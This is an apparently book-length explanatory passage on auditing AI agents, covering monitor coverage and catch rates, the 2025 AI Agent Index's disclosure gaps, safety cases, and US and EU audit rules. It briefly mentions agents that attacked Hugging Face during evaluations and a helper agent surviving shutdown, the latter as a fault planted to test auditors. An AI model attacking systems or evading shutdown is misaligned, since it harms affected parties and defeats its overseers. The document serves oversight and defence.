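To check whether the log is complete, the auditor has to sample payments from the bank's list, because a sample from the log can't include payments the log omits. If the log omits 5 per cent of payments, a random sample of 50 from the bank's list has about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one omitted payment. If it omits 1 per cent, the chance is only about 39 per cent, so finding no omissions in a sample of 50 doesn't prove that the log is complete.

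### "We monitor all agent activity"

Suppose a supplier makes this claim about the support agent it runs for the furniture shop, and the shop hires an auditor to check the claim.

The auditor first needs a count of the agent's sessions that doesn't come from the monitor. The authorisation server issues one credential per session, and its records show 40,000 sessions in October. The monitor received 38,000 of these, or 95 per cent. The other 2,000 came from a trial version of the agent that used real customer files but was not connected to the monitor.

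Next, the auditor confirms that the monitor receives the agent's whole trajectory. A monitor that received only the agent's messages to customers couldn't detect that the agent had opened the wrong file. The auditor then inserts 50 invented harmful sessions, and 45 of them raise an alert, a catch rate of 90 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 79 to 96 per cent). Finally, the auditor finds that staff deal with 80 per cent of alerts in time to prevent harm, while the rest arrive at night and wait until morning.

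Together, these figures suggest that someone steps in on time in about $0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \approx 68$ per cent of harmful sessions. The true figure may be lower, because a forgotten trial version is probably riskier than the main one. The supplier could have believed its claim even though nobody stepped in on time in about a third of harmful sessions. It should replace the claim with the three percentages, which the auditor can measure again next quarter.

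Developers' statements about monitoring need the same scrutiny. OpenAI said in August 2026 that monitoring had long been an important part of its model development, but that it had focused on internal deployments and large reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model earns rewards for good results), which it considered the riskiest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in cyber-security evaluations, which belong to neither group. A buyer who had asked OpenAI in June whether it monitored its models could have received a truthful "yes" without learning whether the monitoring covered those evaluations.

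### What the AI Agent Index found

Public documents rarely contain enough information for checks like these. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what companies had disclosed about 30 agents by the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates, found mainly through searches by AI models. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things outside the chat, and handle varied tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. The 30 that qualified were 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

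The researchers used public material to fill in 45 fields for each agent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

Eight of the fields concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries for the 30 agents were empty. For 25 agents, the researchers found no published results from the company's own safety tests. They found documented outside testing for three agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One passage in the paper counts only two.) For the rest, a buyer might find at best a card for the underlying model, which leaves out the tools and permissions that the agent adds.

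Business platforms mostly offered certificates of compliance with general standards. One common standard is SOC 2, under which an accountant reports on a company's controls over areas such as data security. A good SOC 2 report is useful evidence that a company removes former employees' access, but it doesn't normally show whether an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, had such certificates and had undergone a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test.

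Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others had none, although they could run unattended. Some business platforms offered only a switch that stopped every agent at once, which a manager might hesitate to use over one suspicious payment.

Counts like these measure disclosure rather than safety. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and they distinguish "none found" from "none" because a company may share test results privately with customers. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and it was one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. An agent with no known incidents or concerns may be safer or may have attracted less attention. The index also left out specialised agents and those that developers use internally, so it would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Because the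 selection criteria changed after the 2024 edition, comparing the two editions wouldn't show whether disclosure is improving.

A buyer can still use the empty fields as a list of questions for the seller. A seller who has test results but won't publish them can show them under a confidentiality agreement. If the seller refuses, the buyer has a reason to limit the agent's permissions or consider another seller.

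### Safety cases

Even a helpful seller may hand over test results without explaining why they show that the product is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The writer of a safety case states a claim, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each.

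For the purchasing agent, the main claim might be that an attacker who controls it can't steal more than $10,000 in five working days. It could rest on four smaller claims:

1. The payment service lets through at most $2,000 a day without approval. The evidence is a set of attempts to exceed the limit, including attempts that use helper agents.
2. The agent has no other way to spend money. The evidence is a list of its credentials and network connections.
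3. Approvers reject every fraudulent payment above that limit. The evidence is a trial with planted false invoices.
4. Somebody compares the log with the bank's records every week and can stop the agent. The evidence is a series of drills.

Suppose the trial shows that approvers let through a tenth of fraudulent payments by value. An attacker who requests $100,000 a day would then get $11,800 a day, or $59,000 in five days. The main claim fails, and a reader can see why. A reader given only a folder of certificates would probably have missed the problem. The company can lower the total amount the agent may pay in a day, improve the approval process, or admit that the possible loss is $59,000.

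OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training. OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation and asks for something less for now. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

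OpenAI concedes that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An engineer can often estimate how a valve will fail from the records of thousands of similar valves, but a developer that wants to continue a training run has to use tests of an earlier checkpoint to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. AISI's tests of two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints, a month apart, show how quickly such evidence can go out of date.

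A well-organised argument does not make weak evidence stronger. If a safety case cited Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests, a hurried reader might miss that Apollo gave those rates little weight.

People preparing a safety case may also set out to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the work had become largely a paperwork exercise. AI developers face close competition, which gives them at least as much reason to conclude that their systems are safe.

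Defenders of safety cases could reasonably reply that a written argument gives critics something definite to attack. But it needs a critic with access to the evidence and the power to delay the run. A more recent OpenAI proposal has a similar gap. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each agreed capability threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal leaves open where that threshold lies and how a developer would pass.

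### Who has to submit to a check

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce serious risks. Its voluntary code of practice adds detail and expects outside evaluation, with exceptions. Developers still decide how to apply this to internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU's and California's rules, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

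The EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems require developers to monitor their systems after sale and deployers to monitor them in use. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first US state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the duty starts in January 2028 and applies to frontier model developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year.

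California regulates AI auditors. From January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of government-approved auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires companies to be audited, although an audit may reduce their legal liability. An executive order has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

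The only federal arrangement is the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, which six companies signed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

| Rules | Who checks | What they may see | What follows from failure |
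|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office, plus outside evaluators under the code | Documents and, for an official evaluation, the model | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | For most listed uses the maker first, then national authorities | Technical documents and logs | Fines of up to the same amounts for most large companies |
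| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor that the developer hires | Material covered by the Act's access rules | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, which only the Attorney General can pursue |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | A registered auditor, if the company wants an audit | Whatever the agreed scope covers | No penalty for going without an audit |
| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Whatever the company agrees to show | No legal penalty |

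The Illinois penalties are small for the companies concerned, since even $3 million is only 0.6 per cent of the revenue at which the duty begins. Publishing audit results may matter more, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists requirements to publish them as well as to report and keep them.

The Illinois audit also tests compliance rather than whether a model is safe. The Act requires each large developer to write and publish its own safety framework. An auditor can easily show that a developer broke a promise to "review every trajectory within a day", but will struggle to show that it broke a promise of "appropriate monitoring". Developers have a reason to promise less if regulators judge them by their own promises. Illinois could reduce this risk by setting a minimum that every framework must meet, with numbers where possible.

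The White House accord is even vaguer. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Twenty days before OpenAI signed the accord, the company's policy chief, Lehane (2026), asked for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Several bills in Congress would require independent audits, but according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, none has become law.

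The American measures focus mainly on large developers, so a company that buys an ordinary purchasing agent can't assume anyone has audited it. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with developers, restrict what AI systems may do, and arrange a way to suspend them. The contract should also give the buyer the right to carry out the checks in the first table, because the seller has little reason to allow them once it has been paid.

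### Who audits the auditors

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the Illinois law requires an audit from a profession that doesn't exist. The Transparency Coalition is more hopeful in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, which compares future AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison works for logs and permissions, which an auditor can check against independent records much as an accountant checks a cash balance, but less well for a monitor's catch rate or a model's tendency to break rules, which the field has no agreed way to measure.

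It also shares an old problem with accounting, where the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose six developers need an annual audit and three firms can provide one. A firm with two of these clients would lose half its business if it offended one. California has sensible rules on auditor independence, but the developer still pays the auditor. The rules bar auditors with a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also prevent auditors from judging their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit.

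Unpaid work doesn't guarantee independence either. METR worked at OpenAI without payment, but OpenAI still chose which dates METR could examine. A regulator could assign auditors to developers, pay the auditors from a common levy, and let them widen the scope of an audit when they find a problem. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised will need similar protection.

Accreditation can help a buyer judge a tester's competence. In August 2026, CREST, an international non-profit body for the cyber-security industry, launched a standard for firms that test systems built on generative AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* explains that companies previously had no independent way to tell whether a tester understood attacks such as prompt injection. The accreditation covers the testing firm and doesn't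 certify the agents it tests.

Buyers could easily confuse it with another CREST scheme, for security firms that use AI responsibly in their own work, which Simpson (2026) announced a month earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms accredited under that earlier scheme for penetration testing. One is Packetlabs, which also carried out the penetration test of HubSpot's Breeze. Packetlabs may be good at testing agents, but this accreditation is for using AI to test other systems, so a buyer would need to ask whether the firm also has the newer one.

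Regulators could also test auditors, as a deployer tests a monitor. They could give each firm a system with, say, ten known faults and count how many it reports. The faults might include a missing log entry, a credential that never expires, and a helper agent that survives shutdown. After a real incident, regulators could check whether the last audit had covered the control that failed. This should be possible in California, where auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.
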